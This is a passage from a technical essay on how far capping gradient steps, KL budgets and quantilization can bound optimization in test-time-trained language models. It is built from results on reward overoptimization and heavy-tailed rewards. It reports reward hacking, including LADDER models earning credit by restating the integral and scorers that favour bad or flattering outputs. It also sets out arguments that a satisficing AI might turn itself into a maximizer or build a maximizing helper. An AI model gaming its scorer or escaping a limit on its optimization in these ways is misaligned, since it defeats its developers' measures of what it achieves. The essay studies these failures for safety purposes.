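| 50 steps, entropic, fixed $\beta$ | Stored solutions, PUCT | 1,484 |
| 50 steps, entropic, adaptive $\beta$ | Stored solutions, simpler rule | 1,329 |
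| 50 steps, entropic, adaptive $\beta$ | Stored solutions, PUCT | 1,203 |

Six of these runs took the same number of gradient steps with the same number of rollouts per step, but the runtimes of their best kernels ranged from 5,329 to 1,203 microseconds. The choice of objective alone accounts for the difference between 1,986 and 1,203 microseconds.

How much of the improvement comes from the weight updates depends on where rollouts start. The same kind of update reduces the time by about 1 percent when every rollout starts from scratch and by 42 percent when rollouts start from stored solutions. Search from stored solutions helps a great deal even with frozen weights, but without training, both the average and the best rewards eventually stopped improving. The table seems to report one run per setting, so luck could explain the smaller gaps. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also note that more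 tuning might have helped the weaker versions.

Storing partial solutions can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed to find a good one. Suppose a great kernel takes ten successive improvements, and the model finds each one in 1 percent of its attempts. The chance of making all ten in a single attempt is $0.01^{10}$, equivalent to about 66 bits of optimization. If the system stores each improvement and starts from it next time, it needs about 100 attempts per improvement, or 1,000 in all. A frozen model can therefore reach a 66-bit result with about 1,000 scored attempts and no gradient steps. But this works only if each partial improvement raises the score. TTT-Discover applies only to problems with continuous rewards and leaves sparse or binary rewards to future work.

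Stored solutions help more on some problems than on others. Liu and colleagues ran TTT-Discover's search on the Erdős problem with the same 120-billion-parameter model but frozen weights, and reached 0.380945, worse than both the best human bound and plain sampling. Adding written notes on past attempts lowered this to 0.380862, slightly better than the 0.380876 from weight updates.

### The same budget with a different update

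*CURIO* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) kept TTT-Discover's budget of 50 steps with 512 rollouts each, along with its LoRA rank, optimizer and learning rate, but changed what the update rewards. Feng, Yu and colleagues worried that training on the highest scores makes a model abandon weak but promising ideas too early. They added a small network that learns to predict how the language model's internal state will change with each token. The update gives a token a bonus if it wasn't the model's most likely choice and the network predicted the change unusually badly.

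They compared CURIO with their own version of TTT-Discover on Qwen3 models with 8 to 235 billion weights, averaging three runs per setting. One problem was to fill a 29 by 29 matrix with 1s and −1s to make its determinant as large as possible. On the largest model, CURIO scored 0.928 and TTT-Discover 0.785, a gain of 18 percent with the same cap on the model's steps. On the smallest model, CURIO scored 0.605 and TTT-Discover 0.581. The two systems tied on circle packing.

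The comparison has some weaknesses. Feng and colleagues chose the strength of the bonus for most problems from a trial on those same problems, and they report averages without the variation between runs. Their version of TTT-Discover also did a little worse than the original. On the Erdős problem, where lower is better, their version averaged 0.380995 with the 8-billion-weight model. Yuksekgonul and colleagues had reported 0.380932 for the original on that model, the same as CURIO's average. On the matrix problem with the 14-billion-weight model, a search with frozen weights beat their version by 0.590 to 0.586.

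It is also easy to undercount the gradient steps in CURIO. The extra network trains on batches of 8 rollouts, so it takes up to 64 gradient steps for each step of the language model, or up to 3,200 in a full run. A cap of 50 steps on the language model doesn't count these. The total of 25,600 rollouts is also nominal, because the archive begins with a single solution and can't supply eight unrelated starting points at first. Feng and colleagues add that runs with equal numbers of rollouts can differ in tokens and cost.

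### Practice on easier integrals

In LADDER, Simonds and Yoshiyama use test-time reinforcement learning on problems with right-or-wrong answers. Easier variants of the problems matter because a model that fails every attempt at a hard integral gets no reward to learn from.

The test used the 20 questions of the 2025 qualifying exam for the MIT Integration Bee. Earlier training on variants of questions from past years had already raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 50 to 73 percent. For each question the model still got wrong, the system generated about 800 variants and trained the model on them for up to 100 steps. The model then solved three or four more questions, which raised its score to 90 percent. Those questions took between 3 and 30 steps, so a cap of 10 would have allowed only some of the gains.

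After 100 steps of the same procedure, the model as it was before practicing on earlier exams still couldn't answer any of the questions that the practiced model had learned to solve. The starting model mattered more here than the number of steps, as it did in the experiments on random weight changes and on training only 13 numbers.

Simonds and Yoshiyama report that test-time training did better than giving the practiced model 100 attempts at each question. The comparison favors training, which generated many more than 100 attempts on the variants. The system also counted a question as solved if a correct answer appeared at any point during training, so part of the gain may come from repeated attempts with access to a checker.

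### Predicting the input and rewarding the result

A step that predicts the input and a step that follows a reward use the same kind of gradient. Both change the probability of some text. Leaving aside the details of each method, the weights move along

$$\text{prediction: } \nabla \ln p(x) \qquad\qquad \text{reward: } \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (w_i - 1)\,\nabla \ln p(y_i)$$

In the first expression, $x$ is text the system received. In the second, $y_1$ to $y_n$ are the model's own attempts, and each weight $w_i$ depends on its attempt's score. Attempts with a weight above 1 become more likely, and those below 1 become less likely.

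The first expression doesn't depend on the consequences of the model's answers. Early test-time training used losses of this type. According to *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the original 2020 method adapted an image classifier by having it predict how far an image had been rotated, and a later version had it fill in hidden parts of the image. These updates can make the classifier more accurate, but they don't select for accuracy. Likewise, a language model that trains on a programming manual may start to write faster kernels, but if the manual is full of bad advice, the same steps lower the loss just as well while making the kernels slower. Even if the model's last answer influenced what the user typed next, the gradient treats the user's text as fixed and gives the answer no credit for it.

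In a reward step, measured results determine which attempts become more likely. If the developer rewarded running time instead of its inverse and kept the same steps, rollouts and learning rate, TTT-Discover would search for the slowest kernel that still gives correct output. Within a cap of 50 steps, training on a reward can therefore select for a particular outcome, while training on a pure prediction loss cannot, unless outer training has tied the prediction to an outcome in the ways described earlier.

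Some systems reward a model for agreeing with its own majority answer, rather than for an outcome in the world. A reward selects for whatever the scorer measures, which may differ from what the developer wants. LADDER's scorer compares an answer with the true integral over five short, randomly chosen intervals. In early versions, models got credit for writing the integral sign again, so Simonds and Yoshiyama had to add filters to block such answers.

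### What to cap besides steps

The most obvious addition to a cap on gradient steps is a cap on rollouts per step. Raising that number from 512 to 5,120 would multiply TTT-Discover's search by ten without adding a gradient step. The length of each rollout also matters, as does the time its programs may run, because those programs can optimize on their own. In the mathematical problems, each program may run for ten minutes, or up to 178 days in total over 25,600 rollouts. Some of the early progress on the first autocorrelation inequality came from programs that used Adam to improve a construction. Adam also takes gradient steps, but the cap excludes them because they don't change the model's weights.

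Reward queries need their own limit, since one rollout can make several. In *HarnessTTT* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a rollout may revise a program and have it scored repeatedly, up to a fixed number of times. Selecting a candidate after training also uses measurements. For the TriMul kernel, Yuksekgonul and colleagues took the 20 best candidates from the run, timed each three more times and submitted the one that was fastest on average.

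A cap on reward queries bounds optimization power, by an argument similar to the earlier one about counting adapters. Suppose a system gets at most $m$ answers from a checker, each either "right" or "wrong". If the checker flipped coins instead, it would give the same answers with probability at least $2^{-m}$, and the system would then do the same thing. Accurate answers therefore can't make any result more than $2^m$ times as likely as coin flips would, so the checker contributes at most $m$ bits. This bound holds for any number of gradient steps. It is restrictive with ten queries but far too loose to be useful with 25,600. It also doesn't cover rewards such as a precise running time, which provide more than one bit per query. The bound is relative to a system trained on random rewards, which can behave quite differently from the starting model.

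Stored solutions preserve progress when the weights are reset. If a developer restores the starting weights after every 50 steps but keeps the archive of solutions, each run begins from the best solutions of the last one. To start each run afresh, the developer must also empty the archive. Within a run, the number of times the system can build on its own results limits how many successive improvements it can make. TTT-Discover picks new starting points at each of its 50 steps, so a solution can be at most 50 revisions away from where the run began.

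The number of runs per problem needs a cap too, because keeping the best of several runs adds selection without making any run longer.

Finally, the cap on gradient steps has to cover every model that learns, because the model that produces the solutions may take none. Ma and colleagues freeze the model that solves the problem and train a second model to write its prompts, tools and control settings, using the solver's scores as the reward. With a solver of 9 billion parameters, this system reached 0.380919 on the Erdős problem, which also beats the best human bound. With equal numbers of rollouts, it got better results sooner than training the solver did. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) takes a similar approach, training a small model to propose changes of strategy while a larger frozen model writes the programs.

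## How far the adapted model drifts, and what a KL budget limits

The third link in the argument for a step cap connects behavior to outcomes. If we measure behavior change as KL divergence, this link depends on how much KL a capped number of steps produces and how much improvement a given amount of KL allows.

### How KL adds up over steps

For small changes, KL grows with the square of the change. Suppose a model answers yes or no with equal probability. Raising the probability of yes to 0.55 gives a KL divergence of 0.005 nats from the starting model, and raising it to 0.60 gives 0.020, four times as much. The starting point is the bottom of a valley, where the slope is zero and only the curvature counts. For a small weight change $\Delta$,

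$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \Delta^\top F\, \Delta$$

where the matrix $F$, called the Fisher information, describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to each direction of weight change.

Suppose each of $T$ steps would produce a KL of $\varepsilon$ on its own. If all the steps are the same vector, $\Delta$ is $T$ times as long as one step, and the KL is $T^2\varepsilon$. If the steps point in unrelated directions, so that the cross terms in the formula vanish, their contributions simply add up to $T\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 50$,

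$$T^2\varepsilon = 25 \text{ nats} \qquad\qquad T\varepsilon = 0.5 \text{ nats}$$

The two runs have the same step cap and the same KL per step, but one drifts fifty times as far as the other. Total drift can be zero if the steps cancel out.

The approximation is for small changes, so it may be badly off at 25 nats. But the square law is exact for a normal distribution whose mean shifts while its standard deviation stays fixed. The KL is then half the square of the shift, with the shift measured in standard deviations. Fifty shifts of about 0.14 standard deviations in the same direction add up to about 7.1, which gives a KL of 25 nats.

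A model that trains on the same reward at every step is probably closer to the first case than one that takes a single step on each of many unrelated passages. For example, TTT-Discover takes 50 steps of 1 bit each. If it kept the better half of its outputs every time, those steps would add up to 50 bits. It instead reweights its outputs exponentially, and if rewards were normally distributed, 50 such steps would come to $50^2$, or 2,500 bits. Real rewards have a maximum, so this figure is not a forecast.

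The total also depends on the reference model. Many developers subtract a penalty from the reward during training, equal to $\lambda$ times the KL from a reference model. The optimal model under this penalty multiplies the reference probability of each output by $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $r$ is the output's reward, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Some developers also periodically reset the reference to the current model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that $k$ rounds of this multiply the probabilities by $e^{kr/\lambda}$, so the result should match that of a single round with a penalty $k$ times weaker. In its experiments, the proxy reward behaved roughly as predicted, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets, which this argument can't explain.

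A test-time system that keeps its updated weights between queries could have the same problem. If it measures KL from the weights it had after the previous query, each query's update can stay within budget while the model drifts further and further from the one the developer tested.

### Gold and proxy rewards

The best evidence that a step cap can work comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The paper studies reward models, networks that score answers by predicting which ones people would prefer. A reward model is only a proxy for people's preferences, and measuring the damage from optimizing it would normally take a very large number of human judgments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights in place of human judges. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models,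 with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on those labels.

They then optimized language models against the proxies, either by best-of-n sampling or by reinforcement learning with PPO, and tracked the gold score. It rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With $d$ as the square root of the KL from the starting model, these curves fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

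The coefficients $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy's size and training data. Larger proxies and more data gave better gold scores. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the best-of-n curve using results up to $n = 1{,}000$, about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$, about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning curve can't be right near zero KL, because its slope is infinite at zero.

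Without a KL penalty, KL grew approximately with the square of the number of PPO steps, as with the aligned steps above. This makes $d$ roughly proportional to the step count, so the second curve also shows how the gain depends on when training stops. Stopping too early loses much less of the peak gain than stopping too late. Whatever the values of $a$ and $b$, stopping at half the best number of steps keeps 85 percent of the peak gain, running for twice the best number keeps 61 percent, and running for 2.7 times the best number keeps none.

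A KL penalty had much the same effect as early stopping in these experiments. The gold score depended only on how far the model had moved, and the penalty only made that score settle sooner. At a given KL, the penalty allowed a higher proxy score but no better gold score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton caution that this result may be particularly sensitive to their training settings.

The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, which train a language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. They used models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights to summarize Reddit posts, and GPT-4 judged the summaries. Quality again rose and then fell as KL increased. Runs with loose KL limits did best after a quarter of one pass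 through the data, then got worse.

For a fixed method, model and reward, a cap on gradient steps can stop training before the proxy and the true goal diverge. But the developer has to find the right cap by checking true outcomes, and that cap may not work for another setup. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, the smallest model reached a much higher KL than the larger ones under the same penalty, and it began to deteriorate almost immediately.

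KL isn't comparable across methods either. PPO's gold score rose less per nat than best-of-n sampling's and began to fall at a larger KL. Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore advise against using KL to compare how strongly different methods optimize. They also warn that "extremely small but well targeted perturbations" could change behavior substantially within a small KL budget.

### An upper bound on the gain

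How much could a perfectly targeted change achieve? If the starting model's rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, a KL budget of $K$ nats limits the gain in average reward to

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}$$

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, give a short proof. Let $p$ be the starting model's distribution, $q$ the adapted model's, and $R$ the reward, with average $\mu$ under $p$. For any function $f$ of the output,

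$$\mathbb{E}_q[f] \le D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) + \ln \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^f\big]$$

This inequality holds because the right side minus the left is itself a KL divergence, between $q$ and the distribution proportional to $p\,e^f$, and so can't be negative. Now let $f = t(R - \mu)$ for some positive number $t$. For a normal distribution, the last term is $t^2\sigma^2/2$. Dividing by $t$ gives

$$\text{gain} \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

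The right side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. No smaller bound is possible, because multiplying the starting probabilities by $e^{tR}$ and rescaling them achieves exactly this gain.

Best-of-25,600 sampling has a KL of 9.15 nats, so the bound is $\sqrt{18.3}$, or about 4.3 standard deviations. The expected maximum of 25,600 draws from a normal distribution is about 4.1 standard deviations above the mean, so simple selection comes within 5 percent of the most that any method could achieve with the same KL.

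The bound is 7.1 standard deviations for the 50-step run at 25 nats and 1.0 for the 50-step run at 0.5 nats. If a model reached the first bound, its average answer would be as good as the best of about 1.3 trillion answers from the starting model. At the second bound, it would be as good as the best of about six. Because both runs take the same number of steps, this difference shows up in the KL but not in the step cap.

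The bound also limits how much worse outcomes can get, since the proof also works for $-R$. If the true reward is normally distributed under the starting model, a budget of 0.02 nats can't lower its average by more than 0.2 standard deviations, even if the system optimizes a badly flawed proxy. The third link therefore holds under this assumption.

### Setting the budget by the amount of feedback

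Aouad and colleagues also ask how large the budget should be when the proxy comes from a limited amount of preference data. In their model, every possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward, and a given prompt makes a fraction $p$ of all responses relevant. A dataset of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ responses and reveals nothing about any others. On average, at most $2pM$ of the compared responses are relevant to a new prompt, so the gain can't exceed what one would get by choosing the best of them. Combining this with the KL bound gives

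$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

KL beyond about $\ln(pM)$ therefore can't improve the true reward further and only adds to the risk of exploiting errors in the proxy. If 1 percent of responses are relevant, 300,000 comparisons support a budget of about 8.7 nats, and collecting ten times as many raises the budget by only 2.3 nats.

To test this, they used a reward model with 70 billion weights as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion weights on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score each proxy could reach grew roughly with $\sqrt{\ln M}$. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2 percent of the variation, $\ln M$ 99.0 percent, $\sqrt{M}$ 80.3 percent and $M$ 57.1 percent. The two logarithmic formulas therefore fitted that proxy almost equally well, but $\sqrt{\ln M}$ fitted the larger proxies significantly better.

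These experiments selected or reweighted answers from a frozen model, so they don't show whether the rule holds when training changes the weights. They also used no human preferences. Still, the rule bases the KL budget on how much the developer knows about the goal, and a fixed number of steps doesn't reflect that knowledge.

### Heavy-tailed rewards

The proof of the $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ bound needs the average of $e^{tR}$ to be finite. It isn't if the distribution of rewards has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values become rarer more slowly than any exponential function. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL budget then does not limit the average reward, because some other distribution has an average as high as one likes and a KL divergence from the original as small as one likes.

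We can construct it by picking a high threshold $t$ and raising the total probability of rewards above $t$ to $c/t$, where $c$ is a constant. The average reward rises by at least about $c$, however large $t$ is. As $t$ grows, the KL shrinks toward zero because the adapted model produces the extreme outputs less and less often.

Suppose the starting model's reward exceeds any $t \ge 1$ with probability $1/t^3$. The average reward is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87. The table shows the results for $c = 10$.

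| Threshold $t$ | Chance of exceeding $t$, before | After | Gain in average reward | KL, nats | $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10^{-9}$ | 1 in 100 | 15 | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| 100,000 | $10^{-15}$ | 1 in 10,000 | 15 | 0.0024 | 0.060 |
| 10,000,000 | $10^{-21}$ | 1 in 1,000,000 | 15 | 0.000034 | 0.0071 |

In the last row, the gain is about 2,000 times what the formula for normal rewards would allow. If the extreme rewards come from errors in the proxy, the true outcome may not improve at all.

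Kwa and colleagues proved only that such models exist, and ordinary training may not find them. They still expect trouble when a developer caps KL at a fixed value, because a system could then raise its proxy reward most efficiently by making its rare exploits more extreme while lowering the quality of its ordinary answers. This prediction comes from an informal model, not an experiment.

They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found none. Rewards for 16,000 ordinary answers from a Llama model were close to normally distributed. A search for strange token sequences with very high scores also found nothing dangerous. Producing the best one in 1 percent of answers would take about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. But the search covered a tiny part of the space, so it can't rule out heavier tails.

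Stronger optimization can make the true outcome worse even when the proxy's errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues argue that it keeps improving the outcome if the errors are also independent of true quality, but Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw the outcome decline. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors aren't independent, so the outputs with the largest errors also tend to be worse.

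A KL penalty does not correct such errors when two outputs are equally likely before optimization. As *GARDO* (2025) points out for diffusion models, the penalty then cancels out and the proxy alone determines which output becomes more likely. With a penalty strength of 0.1, a bad output that scores 0.5 higher on the proxy than an equally likely good one becomes about 148 times as probable as the good one.

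### A divergence that responds to extreme outputs

Heavy tails defeat KL because it averages the logarithm of the density ratio, which grows slowly. If the adapted model produces an output a billion times as often as the starting model did, the logarithm is only 20.7, and KL multiplies it by the output's small probability. The Rényi divergence of order 2 averages the ratio itself and takes the logarithm afterward:

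$$D_2(q\,\|\,p) = \ln \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\right]$$

In the three rows of the table it is 11.5, 16.1 and 20.7 nats, so it rises where KL falls.

A limit on this divergence does limit the gain whenever the reward has a finite standard deviation. The gain equals the average, under the starting model, of $(q/p - 1)(R - \mu)$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that is at most

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{e^{D_2} - 1}$$

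At 0.5 nats, the limit is 0.8 standard deviations. For large budgets, though, it grows exponentially and soon becomes useless.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a bound that grows much more slowly, as a power of the Rényi divergence, in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. It covers tails somewhat lighter than those in the table. They also compared the two divergences in training. They trained a language model with 1.5 billion weights on rewards from a small proxy model for up to 1,500 steps, and used a stronger reward model for the gold score. To create heavy tails, they raised the size of each proxy reward to a power of up to 10 while keeping its sign. This exaggerates extreme scores without changing which answer scores higher.

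With a KL penalty, the proxy reward generally kept rising while the gold score rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, the gold score rose and leveled off. Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than KL, so the same penalty strength restrains the model more, which may explain some of the benefit.

Zhang, Li and colleagues created these heavy tails on purpose and don't claim that ordinary reward models have them. In a second experiment, the tails came from the reward model's own weaknesses. The researchers trained a model to find token sequences, whether or not they made sense as text, that a reward model with 8 billion weights would overrate. Under a KL penalty, the attacked reward model's scores kept rising while a separate reward model's scores eventually fell. Under the Rényi penalties, both sets of scores rose and then stabilized.

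### Measuring KL after adaptation

A developer can't calculate KL from the number of steps alone, because it also depends on how closely the steps align in direction and how sensitive the model's outputs are to them. The reliable way to enforce a KL budget is to measure KL after adaptation and restore the starting weights if it is over budget. This is fairly easy with a LoRA adapter, because switching the adapter off restores the starting model.

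The KL divergence can't be computed exactly in practice, because that would require summing over every possible response. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, describe the usual alternative, which is to sample responses from the adapted model, compute each one's probability under both models, and average the logarithms of the ratios. This estimate is right on average but noisy, and it can be negative even though KL never is.

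A single sample gives a poor estimate of the KL. For the model that outputs yes with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5, a sampled yes gives an estimate of $\ln 1.2 = 0.18$, and a sampled no gives $\ln 0.8 = -0.22$. The true KL is 0.020, so both estimates are far off, and the estimate is negative 40 percent of the time.

Amini and colleagues reduce the noise by using probabilities the models already compute. Both models assign a probability to every possible next token at each position in a sampled response, so the program can calculate the exact KL at each position and add up the results. In the yes-or-no example, this gives 0.020 every time. For longer responses some noise remains, because the earlier tokens are still sampled, but the method is never noisier than plain sampling and needs no extra computation. It gave the most stable estimates of the methods they tested on a GPT-2 model fine-tuned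 to write positive movie reviews.

For a system that adapts to each query, most of the computation needed to measure drift goes to running the starting model over responses that the adapted model has already written. One response may be too few for a reliable estimate, and sampling more makes the user wait longer. Drift toward rare outputs is even harder to detect. In the first row of the heavy-tail table, the adapted model's average reward is eleven times the starting model's, but 20 plain samples would contain no extreme output 82 percent of the time. The estimate would then be slightly below zero, and the developer would see no drift.

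The scoring function can also be wrong about the outputs the adapted model favors, even when the KL is low. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) analyze a model that occasionally produces bad outputs, which the scorer mistakenly rates above good ones. Suppose one output in 1,000 is bad, and the scorer gives bad outputs 1 and good ones 0 when their true values are −1 and 0. The scorer's mean squared error on the starting model's outputs is only 0.004. But optimizing against this scorer with a KL penalty of strength 0.1 makes 96 percent of outputs bad, at a KL of 6.4 nats, which is less than the KL of best-of-25,600 sampling.

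Checking more of the starting model's outputs may not help much. If there are 1,000 bad outputs and each check corrects only the score of the output checked, 1.9 million checks are not enough. There is still a 95 percent probability that at least a fifth of the optimized model's outputs are bad. Dandapanthula and colleagues instead check outputs that a model optimized against this scorer, or a similar one, might produce. About 20,000 of these checks would be enough to correct every error with the same probability. A real scorer would probably generalize from one correction to similar outputs, so the actual difference between the two methods should be smaller. In their experiments on clinical notes and flattering answers, reward hacking persisted after corrections based on the starting model's outputs, but corrections based on the outputs they selected reduced it.

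The reported KL also depends on the choice of prompts, because developers usually average it over a set of them. If an adaptation moves the model by 20 nats on one prompt in 1,000 and leaves the others unchanged, the average is 0.02 nats, or zero on a test set without that prompt. This is less of a problem when the system resets after every query, because it can measure KL on the one prompt it is about to answer. When the weights carry over to later queries, KL also matters on prompts that users haven't written yet.

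## Quantilization and mild optimization compared with a step cap

Mild optimization means pursuing a goal to a limited degree by design. The usual example is an AI whose task is to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints the car and stops, while a maximizer might go on to paint spare cars and guard the garage, because each extra precaution makes it slightly more certain that at least one car is pink. Capping the score at 1 for one pink car doesn't prevent this, because a plan with a 99.99 percent chance of success still has a higher expected score than one with a 99.9 percent chance.

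Taking only a few gradient steps resembles mild optimization because both stop short of the maximum. Unlike mild optimization, however, a step cap doesn't directly limit how extreme the result may be. If five steps are enough to reach an extreme solution, a cap of ten doesn't prevent it.

### Why "good enough" may not be mild

Satisficing is a simple way to make an optimizer milder: it accepts any plan that meets a threshold. Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) argues that this may not work for an AI that can modify itself. His example is a satisficer with a threshold of nine expected paperclips, so a 90 percent chance of ten is enough. It could follow a complicated plan to get them, or turn itself into a maximizer, which would then do the planning. A maximizer would get at least as many paperclips on average, so if the complicated plan meets the threshold, becoming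 a maximizer does too, and it may be easier.

A commenter gave an example in which a satisficer can meet its target only by becoming a maximizer. In a game show, the loser of a coin toss gets eight paperclips, while the winner is offered nine and, if it turns those down, ten. A satisficer with a target of nine would accept the nine, so before the toss it expects only 8.5. If it first becomes a maximizer, it will hold out for ten and can expect 9, which meets the target.

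Other commenters objected that a satisficer that already expects to meet its target has no reason to change itself. That seems right, but it has no reason to stay the same either, because every plan above the threshold is equally acceptable. One commenter pointed out that a satisficer might leave itself unchanged and build a maximizing helper, which could keep maximizing after the satisficer had met its target.

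A step cap leaves the same gap, because a model that has taken only ten gradient steps can still write a program that optimizes on its own. TTT-Discover's model wrote such a program.

### Taylor's quantilizer

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different kind of mild optimizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as the actions a person might take. It ranks them by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. If the base distribution contains 1,000 equally likely plans, a 10 percent quantilizer picks one of the best 100, which raises the probability of each of those from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

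In general, let $p(y)$ be the probability of output $y$ under the base distribution and $Q(y)$ its probability under the quantilizer. An output in the top fraction has $Q(y) = p(y)/q$, and an output below it has $Q(y) = 0$. If an output straddles the cutoff, it gets only the probability that is left over, which is less than $p(y)/q$. For every output, therefore,

$$Q(y) \le \frac{p(y)}{q}$$

Now let $c(y)$ be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by $c(y)$ and adding up over all outputs gives

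$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_p[c]$$

If the base plans cause an average of \$1 in damage that the utility function ignores, a 10 percent quantilizer's plans cause at most \$10 on average. This bound holds even if nobody knows what the damage is or which plans cause it. The same bound applies to the probability of any event, if we count the damage as 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise.

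No method with the same guarantee gives more utility than a quantilizer. If a system makes some output more than $1/q$ times as likely as before, the guarantee fails when all the harm comes from that output. Every system with the guarantee must therefore keep each output within that limit. A quantilizer gets the most utility possible under this constraint because it raises the best outputs to their limits until the probabilities add up to 1.

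A quantilizer can also avoid Armstrong's problem. MIRI points out that handing a decision to a maximizer can be a good way to satisfice without being a good way to quantilize. If actions sampled from the base distribution hand the decision to a maximizer once in a million times, a 10 percent quantilizer does so at most once in 100,000.

### Quantilizing with a frozen model

In a 2026 discussion in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, one participant called training a quantilizer an open problem. However, a system with a frozen model and a scoring function can quantilize by sampling, without training. It draws $N$ answers, scores them and returns one at random from the best $qN$.

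This procedure satisfies the bound exactly, even for small $N$. Each of the $N$ draws equals the output $y$ with probability $p(y)$, and the system returns any given draw with probability at most $1/(qN)$. The total probability of returning $y$ is therefore at most $N \times p(y) \times 1/(qN)$, or $p(y)/q$.

Best-of-$n$ sampling is the special case that keeps only one answer. It makes any output at most $n$ times as likely as under the starting model, so best-of-10 has the same guarantee as a 10 percent quantilizer. Best-of-25,600 also has a guarantee, but it allows up to 25,600 times the starting model's expected harm, which may be unacceptable.

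### Whether a step-capped model inherits the bound

For an adapted model to have a similar guarantee, something has to limit its density ratio. Suppose we know that adaptation moves the score, or logit, of every possible next token by at most $\delta$. A token's probability is its exponentiated score divided by the sum for all tokens:

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_w e^{z_w}}$$

The numerator can grow by a factor of at most $e^{\delta}$, and the denominator can shrink by at most the same factor. A token's probability can therefore grow by a factor of at most $e^{2\delta}$. The probability of a whole output is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it, so for an output of $L$ tokens

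$$\frac{p'(y)}{p(y)} \le e^{2\delta L}$$

where $p'$ is the adapted model. With $\delta = 0.01$, each token becomes at most 2 percent more likely. For an output of 1,000 tokens, the limit is $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. A guarantee that the expected cost is at most 485 million times the starting model's is of no practical use.

An output comes close to this limit only if almost all of its tokens were initially very unlikely and nearly every score moved in the direction that favors them. The probabilities of ordinary outputs change much less. If each score moves by at most $\delta$, the KL divergence at each position is at most $\delta^2/2$, and the total for 1,000 tokens is at most 0.05 nats. Azuma's inequality, which bounds the probability that a sum of bounded random terms is far from its expected value, implies that at most about one output in 100 billion is more than ten times as likely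 as it was before. The probability of a one-in-a-million event could rise to barely more than 10 in a million, about the same as under a 10 percent quantilizer.

This weaker guarantee doesn't cover expected cost, since a rare enough output could do enormous damage. It also weakens quickly as outputs get longer. With the same $\delta$ and 10,000 tokens, the inequality allows up to 20 percent of outputs to exceed the factor of ten. TTT-Discover's rollouts were longer still, averaging 16,000 tokens.

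The bigger problem is that a step cap doesn't give the developer a value for $\delta$, because nobody has a useful Lipschitz bound for a large language model. A useful adaptation also often moves some scores by much more than 0.01. Raising a token's probability from 10 to 90 percent requires a $\delta$ of at least 2.2, and the bound then allows a factor of 81 for every token.

### A rare event under a KL budget

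A 10 percent quantilizer has a KL divergence of $\ln 10$, or 2.3 nats, from its base distribution, because every output it can produce is ten times as likely as under that distribution. It can therefore raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to at most one in 100,000. If a developer instead sets only a KL budget of 2.3 nats, the probability of that event could rise to about 20 percent.

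Let $a$ be the probability of the event before adaptation and $b$ its probability afterward. Sorting all outputs into those where the event happens and those where it doesn't can only lower the KL divergence, because it hides any changes within each group. The KL divergence is therefore at least

$$b \ln\frac{b}{a} + (1-b)\ln\frac{1-b}{1-a}$$

A model that keeps the relative probabilities within each group unchanged has exactly this KL. With $a$ at one in a million and $b$ at 20 percent, the first term is $0.2 \times \ln 200{,}000 = 2.44$ and the second is about $-0.18$, for a total of 2.26 nats. A model can therefore produce the event in a fifth of its outputs and still be within budget, while the quantilizer can produce it at most once in 100,000 outputs.

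The table compares the two limits for other amounts of KL, again for an event that starts at one in a million.

| KL, nats | Quantilizer with this KL | Most the quantilizer allows | Most the KL budget allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | top 99% | 1.01 in a million | 0.16% |
| 0.1 | top 90% | 1.1 in a million | 1.2% |
| 1 | top 37% | 2.7 in a million | 9.5% |
| 2.3 | top 10% | 10 in a million | 20% |

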